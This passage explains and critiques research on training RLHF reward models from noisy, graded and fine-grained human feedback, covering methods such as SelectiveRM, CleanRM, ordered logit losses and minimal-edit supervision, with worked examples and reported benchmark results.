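SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections of points with the lowest total penalty. A fixed language model first represents each prompt and answer as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The reward model then predicts a score for every answer. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to predicted scores, and the penalty for each match rises with the distance between the two texts and with the difference between the label and the score. It uses a partial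 version of optimal transport that matches only a set share of the labels instead of all of them, and the reward model learns only from the matched labels.

Suppose ten similar answers explain the side effects of a medicine correctly, but nine are labeled "good" and one "bad". The reward model gives all ten a high score. Matching the "bad" label to one of these answers carries a high penalty because the label and the score conflict. Matching it to a low-scoring answer on another subject also carries a high penalty because the texts are very different. If only 90 percent of the labels need a match, the solution with the lowest total penalty leaves the "bad" label out.

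Pan and colleagues tested the method by reversing labels in three datasets and comparing it with 15 other ways of handling label errors. They scored each reward model's predictions of the original labels with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average label. On HelpSteer, R² rose from 0.087 without correction to 0.308 with the method, compared with 0.275 for the best alternative. The method beat the best alternative by 0.020 on PKU-SafeRLHF and by only 0.005 on UltraFeedback.

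Both parts of the method contributed. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.259 when the matching used similarity between texts but had to include every label, and 0.279 when it could leave labels out but ignored similarity. The best share of labels to match was roughly one minus the error rate, so a developer still needs a rough estimate of that rate.

### Using a few trusted labels

A newer method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects for it instead of discarding labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) assumes that annotators label a good answer bad with probability μ and a bad answer good with probability ν, and that both can vary from answer to answer. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate these rates, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels, which could come from experts or repeated annotation.

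CleanRM trains a small network to predict μ and ν for each answer. With 1 standing for a good label and 0 for a bad one, it then estimates the true label as

(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Optimal transport measures how far these estimates are from the trusted labels on similar answers, and training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the distance. Finally, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss corrected using the predicted rates. When μ and ν both equal e, the correction is the same one Chowdhury and colleagues use. The researchers prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the predicted rates are right and μ + ν is less than 1 for every answer.

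Trusted labels can correct some errors that most annotators share. Suppose annotators give the label "good" to 60 percent of fluent answers that recommend a dangerous dose, so ν is 0.6, and μ is 0.05. If CleanRM estimates these rates correctly, the average estimate of the true label is (0.6 − 0.6) / 0.35 = 0, so the reward model learns that these answers are bad. A filter based on majority vote would instead keep the "good" labels. But the correction works only if the people who supply the trusted labels notice that the dose is dangerous.

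To test the method, Pan and colleagues kept 5 percent of the training labels as trusted and reversed some of the others, with error rates that varied from answer to answer. They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods. The table shows R² for some of them, including the strongest, TrainRef, which also uses trusted labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
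| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Replacing its separate error rate for each answer with a single rate for the whole dataset lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding trusted labels leveled off once they made up about 3 percent of the training data.

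Better reward models also led to safer policies. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and measured its safety on the FFT benchmark. It scored 0.287 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.443 with TrainRef and 0.515 with CleanRM.

These results may not carry over fully to real preference data. The researchers used a reward model's predictions to decide how often to reverse each label, so the errors followed a pattern that another network could learn from the text. Real mistakes may be less predictable. The trusted labels were the datasets' own ratings, divided into good and bad, and for UltraFeedback those ratings came from GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that CleanRM can recover the original labels, including any bias in them. The researchers left pairwise comparisons to future work, so there is no evidence yet for either CleanRM or SelectiveRM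 on the kind of data that most RLHF reward models use.

### How corrections can erase minority views

A correction that treats unusual labels as mistakes can remove real preferences. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer detailed answers, 20 percent prefer short ones, and every label is accurate. An ordinary reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favor of detail, which gives majority labels a loss of 0.22 and minority labels a loss of 1.61. Dropping the 20 percent of labels with the highest loss deletes the minority's choices, and the remaining data suggest that everyone prefers detail. Reversing those labels has the same effect. So does the corrected loss with e = 0.2, because it estimates the share of people who prefer detail as (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 1.

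If the majority is biased, a filter strengthens the bias. Suppose 62 percent of annotators choose a sycophantic answer over a truthful one, which gives a reward gap of 0.49. A filter that drops the 30 percent of labels with the highest loss will remove only votes for the truthful answer. The sycophantic answer then wins 62 of every 70 remaining comparisons, and the gap grows to 2.05. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of SelectiveRM, which may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern that looks like a real preference.

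Training with Collaborative Reward Modeling on UltraFeedback, with no added errors, raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 74.7 to 84.3 percent but lowered accuracy on safety from 68.7 to 56.3 percent. The filter may have removed uncommon pairs that taught the model about safety, though the researchers didn't test this.

Estimates of preference strength have a similar weakness, because they come from models trained on the same binary labels. Averaging ten reward models reduces the effect of training order, but not the effect of mistakes they all share. If the labels don't show that an overdose is worse than a typo, the average won't show it either. The estimates can also miss real disagreement, since reward gaps failed to identify contested pairs in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

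### Asking several annotators about each pair

Repeated annotation avoids this circularity because the added information comes from people. It also reduces random errors. If each annotator is wrong 25 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 15.6 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 10.4 percent of the time.

If random errors are the only problem, however, labeling more pairs is usually a better use of the money than collecting several labels per pair. With an error rate of 25 percent, 30,000 pairs with one label each contain about as much information as 7,500 error-free labels. If each pair instead gets three labels and the majority decides, the same 30,000 judgments cover 10,000 pairs and contain about as much information as 4,700 error-free labels. This comparison assumes that the reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs, which it must do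 anyway to learn from single labels.

Repeated labels are more useful for measuring how often people disagree about a pair, provided the developer keeps the individual votes. Kaufmann and colleagues improved a reward model by using the agreement among four annotators, but they didn't test whether the same number of judgments spread over more pairs would have helped as much.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by relabeling only a small sample. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5 percent of the pairs to estimate the overall error rate. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, collecting five extra judgments for each sampled pair would take 25,000 judgments, compared with 500,000 for the whole dataset. The sample could also provide the trusted labels that CleanRM needs, as long as the people who relabel it don't share the other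 annotators' biases.

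## Labels that record how much better one answer is

Cleaning binary labels doesn't add information about how strong a preference was. Annotators can supply that information with a graded label, which records which answer is better and by how much. Many developers already collect graded labels but simplify them before training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. Its annotators graded the preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then merged the top two grades, losing the distinction between them, and discarded every pair with one of the lower two, even though it had already paid for those pairs.

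Ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats a marginal preference as a full win, which is one reason to discard weak preferences. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weaker the preferences in a dataset, the more the loss computed from single binary labels differs from the loss computed from the true share of annotators who prefer each answer. More annotations would fix this, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a share between 30 and 70 percent to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on the confidence level. They instead train an initial reward model, drop the pairs whose two answers it scores similarly, and train again on the rest. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies, even though the reward model had less data.

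The case is weaker if the loss function can use the grade, because a weak preference then doesn't have to count as much as a strong one.

### Loss functions for graded labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three simple ways to use a grade. If d is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, they are

margin loss = −log σ(d − m),

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d),

soft-label loss = −q × log σ(d) − (1 − q) × log σ(−d).

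Meta introduced the margin loss with Llama 2 and tried values of m from 3 for the strongest grade down to 0 for the weakest. With a higher grade, the chosen answer has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with m equal to 3, 2 or 1. Scaling the loss has the same effect as repeating a strongly preferred pair up to three times. The soft-label loss is label smoothing with a probability q that depends on the grade, for example 95 percent for the strongest of four grades and 65 percent for the weakest.

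The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the rewards apart when the chosen answer already leads by 1 point. For "slightly better", m = 1 and q = 75 percent.

| Loss | Push for the strongest grade | Push for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Only the soft-label loss gives each pair a finite target for the reward gap, which is 2.9 for a 95 percent label and 1.1 for a 75 percent label. With the scaled loss, a pair graded "much better" because the other answer advises an overdose counts three times as much as a pair graded "slightly better" because the other answer has a typo. This matters when the network can't fit both pairs. But the developer chose the factor of three, and the real difference in importance could be far greater.

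*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that developers choose these numbers by intuition, without a model of how people assign grades. It uses an ordered logit model instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model divides the range of possible reward gaps into bands, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries between them. If d is now r(A) − r(B), grades run from "B is much better" up to "A is much better", and t is the upper boundary of a grade's band, then

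P(this grade or a lower one) = σ(t − d).

Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for preferences for B. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted probabilities are 27 percent that an annotator calls A much better, 35 percent better, 20 percent slightly better, 11 percent a tie, and 8 percent that the annotator prefers B.

This model learns a larger reward gap for the overdose than for the typo, even when every annotator agrees on which answer is better. If they all call the correctly spelled answer slightly better, the most probable gap is about 1, the middle of the "slightly better" band. If they all call the safe dose much better, training pushes the gap past 3.

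If the boundaries are learned, they and the rewards can grow without limit. Once every training pair lies in the right band, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further. In one experiment, both kept growing throughout training. Adding a penalty on the squared boundaries stopped this and set the scale of the rewards.

### What a tie means

A tie option lets annotators with no preference say so instead of picking at random. The soft-label loss can use a tie by setting q to 50 percent, which makes the loss lowest when the two rewards are equal. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a tie pushes the gap down by 0.38, while a forced choice would push it up by 0.12 if the annotator picked A or down by 0.88 if they picked B.

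Other researchers extend the Bradley-Terry model with a separate probability for ties. In one such model, from 1967, A wins with probability σ(d − log λ), where λ sets how common ties are. With equal rewards and λ = 3, each answer wins a quarter of the time and half the comparisons end in a tie. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties and developers would have to tune more settings as they add grades. The second objection largely doesn't apply to the ordered logit model, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data. With three grades, it is the same as the 1967 model, with boundaries at log λ and −log λ.

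A tie is harder to interpret when the labels train a policy directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that DPO with soft labels equalizes how much training has raised the probabilities of two equally good answers. It proposes multiplying the gap between those increases by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss, where q is the labeled probability that answer A is better, so that a tie has no effect. Suppose the policy's implied chance of preferring A is 90 percent and the label is 55 percent. The soft-label loss pushes the gap down by 0.35, whereas the modified loss pushes it up by about 0.04. In experiments with labels simulated by a language model, the modified loss did better than the soft-label loss when most labels showed only moderate confidence.

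### Why finer labels vary less

Liu and colleagues explain how grades could help even if all a developer wants to know is the agreement share. They give each label a number Z between 0 and 1. With binary labels, Z is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if the annotator prefers B, and a tie adds the value 0.5. They then make one assumption, which is that the labels are right on average:

E[Z] = the share of people who prefer A to B.

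They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A. Binary labels are then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so their variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With ties, the labels can have the same average if 60 percent of them are 1 and 40 percent are 0.5. Their variance is

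0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.06.

When annotators use only the two levels on either side of the true share, the variance equals the distance from the true share to the level below times its distance to the level above. The table gives the results for evenly spaced levels.

| Share preferring A | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
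| 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.01 |

The variance matters because each label pushes the reward gap by Z − σ(d). Finer labels give the same average push with less random variation. When the share is 80 percent, one three-level label estimates it as precisely as about 2.7 binary labels. When the share is 60 percent, one three-level label is as precise as six binary labels, so ties help most on close pairs. These figures are best cases, because annotators who never use the tie option still produce binary labels.

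Liu and colleagues prove a more general result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model will do as well on new data as in training. Under their assumption, finer labels never increase this complexity, and the average loss is the same however many levels the labels have. With unlimited data, binary and graded labels would therefore produce the same reward model.

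That equivalence shows that grades used this way have little to do with the size of an improvement. Liu and colleagues recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. Under this definition, correcting a typo and correcting an overdose both deserve the top grade, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer. The grades are a more efficient way than binary labels to measure what share of people prefer an answer, but they don't record how much better it is.

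### A test with simulated labels

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues labeled the same pairs at different levels of detail. They took about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset and scored the answers with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They converted each score gap into an agreement share, softened so that the most common shares were between 60 and 70 percent, and drew labels at random according to those shares. Then they trained two small models on each kind of label, five times each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs and on RewardBench.

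| Labels | Llama 1B, Skywork | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, Skywork | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels barely changed accuracy on pairs like those in training, but they raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 to 4 points. Most of the gain came from adding ties. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. The gain depended on the loss function. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap between the two answers' scores is wide enough, five levels improved the 1B model by only 0.8 points over binary labels.

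The simulation makes the assumption true by design and puts binary labels at a disadvantage. For a pair with a 65 percent share, 35 percent of the binary labels favor the answer that the large reward model scored lower. The three-level labels never favor that answer, because the sampling method produces only ties and wins for the higher-scoring answer. Real annotators who pick the worse answer 35 percent of the time are unlikely to stop picking it entirely once they can call a tie. The large reward model also led the RewardBench ranking at the time, so labels that recorded its scores more precisely were likely to improve results on that test.

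In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The table shows RewardBench accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs, measured against the simulated agreement shares.

| Ties in the data | Llama 1B accuracy | Gemma 2B accuracy | Llama 1B loss | Gemma 2B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
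| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding ties improved the reward models' loss much more clearly than their accuracy. Without ties, every label was a full win and the models became far too confident. Ties limited the score gaps, and the models ranked answers about as well with only a quarter as many decisive labels. Models trained only on ties learned nothing about which answers are better. The accuracy figures are too mixed to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a moderate share of ties improves the reward model, since the best share differs between models and most of the differences are within the variation between runs.

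### When labels are not right on average

With human annotators, the assumption that labels are right on average is stronger for graded labels than for binary ones. Binary labels satisfy it if annotators are a fair sample of the population and each reports an honest choice. Graded labels also require annotators to use the scale correctly. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A, but all annotators are cautious and never go beyond "slightly better", which counts as 0.75 for A or 0.25 for B. The average label is then

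0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65,

and the reward model learns a gap of 0.62 instead of 1.39. The annotators have described their own feelings accurately, but Liu and colleagues' method needs them to estimate what other people would choose. The ordered logit model copes better with cautious annotators, because it can learn that "slightly better" covers a wide range of reward gaps.

Moving the boundaries between label levels cannot correct a bias toward the wrong answer. Suppose 80 percent of people would prefer a truthful answer to a sycophantic one if they knew the facts, but only 40 percent of annotators choose it because many share the user's false belief. Binary labels average 0.4, and so do three-level labels that match the annotators' views. The three-level labels have a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.24, so fewer of them are enough for the reward model to learn the wrong value precisely.

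Liu and colleagues' assumption could still hold in this case if the whole population shares the false belief, because their target is what people prefer, not what is true. But a developer who wants truthful answers would get labels that are wrong on average, and adding levels to the scale wouldn't change that average.

### Results with human grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested the loss functions on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which use a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The experiments started from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average RewardBench score for each loss. The ordered logit column shows results for the version that assumes the same boundaries in both directions.

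| Training data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

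The ordered logit model has the best average over the six rows, at 78.5 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for the scaled loss, but it is best in only three of them. The scaled loss is best with Mistral on both datasets, and soft labels are best with Zephyr on HelpSteer2. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the ordered logit model is best in four of six comparisons. Its advantage is plausible but not consistent, and these results don't show which loss would work best with another starting model.

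These comparisons also don't include a reward model trained on the same pairs with binary labels, so they show which way of using the grades works best, but not how much the grades help.

Predicting the grade itself is a more direct test of a reward model. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordered logit model predicted the exact grade 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. The comparison models were trained with the three simpler losses, and boundaries were fitted to their score gaps afterward. The best of them got 16.1 percent exactly right and 48.7 percent within one level.

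That comparison makes the ordered logit model look better than it should. According to Wang and colleagues, about 22 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs average out to a tie and another 33 percent to a slight preference. A program that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one level about 55 percent, better on both measures than all three alternatives. The alternatives probably did so badly because the researchers fitted the boundaries on training pairs, where reward models tend to produce wider score gaps than on new pairs. The ordered logit model does beat the constant guess, so it has learned something about preference strength, but its exact accuracy on its training pairs was 60.2 percent, twice the held-out figure.

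### Noise and the severity of errors

To test how labeling errors affect the ordered logit model, *Beyond Binary Preferences* retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 labels corrupted in two ways. One kind of noise replaced a label with a random grade, and the other moved it one level up or down.

| Labels corrupted | Random grade | One level up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
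| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The drop from 84.3 to 80.4 percent is modest, but randomizing 25 percent of the labels also adds less noise than it seems to. Three of the seven grades mean that the wrong answer is better, so randomizing reverses only about 11 percent of the labels.

The paper calls the second kind "systematic shift noise" and says it models annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But each corrupted label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancel out. The test therefore provides no evidence that the method can withstand a bias that annotators share. Testing that would require moving the labels in one direction, for example toward the longer answer in every pair.

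The last column also shows how much results can vary by chance. The model scored 3.8 points higher with every label shifted than with three quarters of them shifted, although more noise shouldn't help. Many of the differences between loss functions are no larger than that gap.

Another analysis compares the severity of errors on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse answer 3.83 points higher on average. The ordered logit model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50 points. The paper describes the smaller gap as an 87 percent reduction in severity and concludes that the ordered logit model is better calibrated.

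The lower error count favors the ordered logit model, but it is hard to reconcile with the 84.3 percent score. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors would mean about 91 percent accuracy. The benchmark's average weights its categories equally, which may explain part of the difference.

The comparison of severity is less informative because it uses raw reward differences, which depend on each model's scale. Doubling every reward would leave the ranking unchanged but double the size of every error. The penalty on the boundaries keeps the ordered logit model's rewards small, but the Bradley-Terry model has no similar constraint. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model, for example, gave RewardBench answers rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap. Without that adjustment, the 87 percent could reflect better judgment,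 a smaller scale or both.

### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Annotators can also show how much better one answer is by rating each answer separately. Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, so comparisons of the two formats usually mix the effect of the format with that of the data. Wang and colleagues avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by having annotators both rate and compare the same answers. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

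| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7% |

The scaled loss improved on binary training by 1.2 points, while the margin loss did not improve on it. Training on ratings did about as well as the scaled loss, which suggests that the label format matters less than whether the loss uses the strength information. The difference in ratings also had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, so the two kinds of label contain much the same information.

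A model trained on ratings predicts a score from 0 to 4 with a fixed meaning, so it can show that both answers are poor, which a Bradley-Terry model can't do.

The table may understate the value of grades, because the binary model benefited from them too. The filtering that raised agreement among Wang and colleagues' annotators relied on the grades, and binary choices would have allowed only much cruder filtering.

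The grades made the reward model more accurate but didn't clearly improve policies. When Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on the preferences with DPO, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 percent on Arena-Hard. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model scored 85.0 percent with one algorithm and 58.6 percent with another. The training method therefore mattered far more than whether DPO used the grades.

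### Asking which preference is stronger

Grades are hard to compare between people, since one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". Kaufmann and colleagues deal with this in ResponseRank by comparing grades only within one annotator's work. Suppose an annotator clearly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D. The method trains the reward model to give both preferred answers a lead and to make the lead of A over B larger. If the two leads are s₁ and s₂, it maximizes

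e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

With leads of 2 and 1, this is 0.49. If the leads are the wrong way round, it falls to 0.22, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. With a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix graded and binary labels.

With this method, annotator agreement improved the reward model on MultiPref more than stated grades did, and response times didn't help. The small gain from stated grades could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), even after 30 training runs. The gain may be small partly because MultiPref has only two grades, slight and clear, and the method can learn from them only where the same annotator used both. The method also discards ties, which could have served as examples of very weak preferences. With annotator agreement, it needed about 30 percent fewer pairs to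 match ordinary training, but each pair needs several judgments.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators directly which of two preferences is stronger, such as A over B or C over D. Annotators don't have to choose a grade or name a price. The two preferences can also concern different prompts, so an annotator could say that correcting a medical error matters more than improving a poem. Ordinary pairwise labels never contain such comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem depends on their absence. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, comparisons between preferences can determine all the rewards except for their zero point and unit.

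Training uses the weaker preference's reward gap as a margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference).

The gap of the weaker preference stays fixed during each step. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference instead of widening the gap of the stronger one. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin because training was unstable without a cap. They apply the method to DPO, where the gaps come from the policy's own probabilities.

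In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which of two randomly paired preferences was stronger, using a sample of 5,000 preferences. Excluding ties, its judgments matched the order implied by the dataset's own scores 75.4 percent of the time. A larger reward model scored answers from the policy trained on these judgments above those from ordinary DPO on 62.2 percent of prompts, compared with 56.9 percent when the dataset's scores were used as margins and 50.7 percent when they were used in the scaled loss. On AlpacaEval, the policy's advantage over the one trained with score-based margins was within the margin of error. The new labels hardly changed how accurately the policy ranked held-out pairs, at 63.0 percent compared with 62.8 percent for ordinary DPO. A plausible explanation is that information about strength can affect which improvements training prioritizes without changing which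 answer in a pair is better.

Accuracy gains can be misleading here. In an earlier test with labels derived from the dataset's scores, Chittepu and colleagues compared every preference with two weaker ones, which raised ranking accuracy from 71.2 to 80.0 percent. When they replaced those labels with random ones, accuracy rose slightly further. They suggest the gain came mainly from how they selected the pairs, which gave more weight to weak preferences. Despite its higher accuracy, the policy trained this way wrote worse answers than one trained on randomly paired preferences.

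No human annotators took part in these tests. A person would have to keep two prompts and four answers in mind for each judgment, and nobody has measured how consistently people can do this. Annotators who overlook the wrong dose would rank that preference as weak, just as they would give it a low grade.

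## Feedback on parts of an answer

A graded label, like a binary one, applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentence of a 300-word answer decided the choice. The credit problem is to work out which parts of the answer deserve credit or blame. Annotators can solve it directly by marking the parts they object to. Other methods try to infer the same information from ordinary preference pairs.

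### How one label reaches every sentence

Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and a model answers:

"The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. The Sun always lights half of it. The phases appear because the Earth's shadow covers the rest. At full moon we see the whole lit half."

Suppose the third sentence of an answer is false, and an annotator prefers another answer that gets this point right. For simplicity, assume the reward model adds up a score for each sentence and gives both answers the same reward at first. The Bradley-Terry loss then lowers the score of every sentence in the losing answer with a push of 0.5. If the annotator instead marks the false sentence, the model can learn to predict whether each sentence contains an error. The table shows the push on each sentence when the model starts by giving each one a 50% chance of containing an error.

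| Sentence | Whole-answer label | Marked sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon circles the Earth | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| The Sun lights half of it | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| The Earth's shadow causes the phases | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| We see the lit half at full moon | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Whole-answer labels can produce a similar result over many pairs. True sentences appear in both winning and losing answers, so training raises and lowers their scores by roughly equal amounts, while false sentences appear more often in losing answers. But this can take a lot of data. If a false sentence lowers a long answer's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent, that difference reaches twice its standard error after about 400 comparisons.

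The credit problem also arises when the policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that giving all the tokens in an answer the same training signal spreads the penalty for an error over the whole answer, and credit for something else can outweigh it.

### Separate reward models for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They gave annotators a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer written by T5-large, a small language model. Annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also noted missing information, which they could judge only for the answer as a whole.

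The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error. The relevance model judges each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, giving +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factual model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model gives the entire answer one score, which it learns from pairs in the usual way. During policy training, the reward for the token at position t is

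Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log( P(t) / P₀(t) ).

The sum covers every reward model k whose segment ends at that token. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, where P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give the token. The weights w were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If the relevance and fact models judge the Moon answer correctly, each true sentence gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the false one gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, before the completeness score is added.

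Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as stating preferences. In that time they could either mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers, which gives six pairs. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes in earlier work.

### Results on toxicity and question answering

Wu and colleagues first tested whether rewarding a model sentence by sentence helps. They trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward. One version received a single reward at the end, based on the whole text. The other received a reward for each sentence, based on how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, so both versions favor the same texts but deliver the reward at different times.

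The average toxicity of the most toxic of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The timing of the rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each method and it was three times as strong for the whole-text reward. They also used the same toxicity detector to train and grade the models.

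The question-answering experiment used the human marks. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the policy trained on these marks made fewer factual and relevance errors than one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 percent of comparisons and less complete in 9.5 percent. On overall quality, it won 30.5 percent of comparisons (61) and lost 24.5 percent (49), with the rest tied. This difference could easily be due to chance.

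The preference-trained policy was also a weak baseline, because its reward model correctly predicted only 57.2 percent of held-out choices. The completeness model reached 70.9 percent with the same kind of loss, so asking a narrower question seems to have helped even without marked spans.

### Supervision from minimal edits

Annotators can also show where an answer goes wrong by correcting it. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose editing the rejected answer as little as possible and using the edited version as the preferred one. In the Moon answer, an editor could change the third sentence to "The phases appear because our view of that half changes." The two versions would then differ in only six of their 35 words.

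The reward model gives each token a reward r and averages them. If both versions have T tokens and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, then

R(edited) − R(original) = (1/T) × Σ over changed positions of [ r(new) − r(old) ].

When an answer is paired with a corrected version of itself, the scores of the unchanged tokens cancel in the loss, so training credits only the correction. With ordinary pairs, this canceling happens only on average over many examples. Even with corrected pairs, it assumes that unchanged text gets the same score in both versions, but a network may score the last sentence differently when the third sentence changes.

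A minimal edit also reduces confounding. Earlier, a reward model gave length a bonus of 0.85 because the more accurate answer was longer in 70 percent of pairs. If both versions are the same length, length can't predict which one won, so training gives it no bonus. The edit also keeps tone, formatting and vocabulary nearly fixed.

Real edits can change more than the error. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the edit replaces iron with aluminum in a list of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but it also replaces the explanation of iron's role with a longer one about aluminum. If editors usually add text when they correct an error, length will predict the label again.

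In the experiment, the AI model Claude 2 made the edits instead of people. The table shows how often Claude preferred each policy's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each figure has an uncertainty of 1.8 points.

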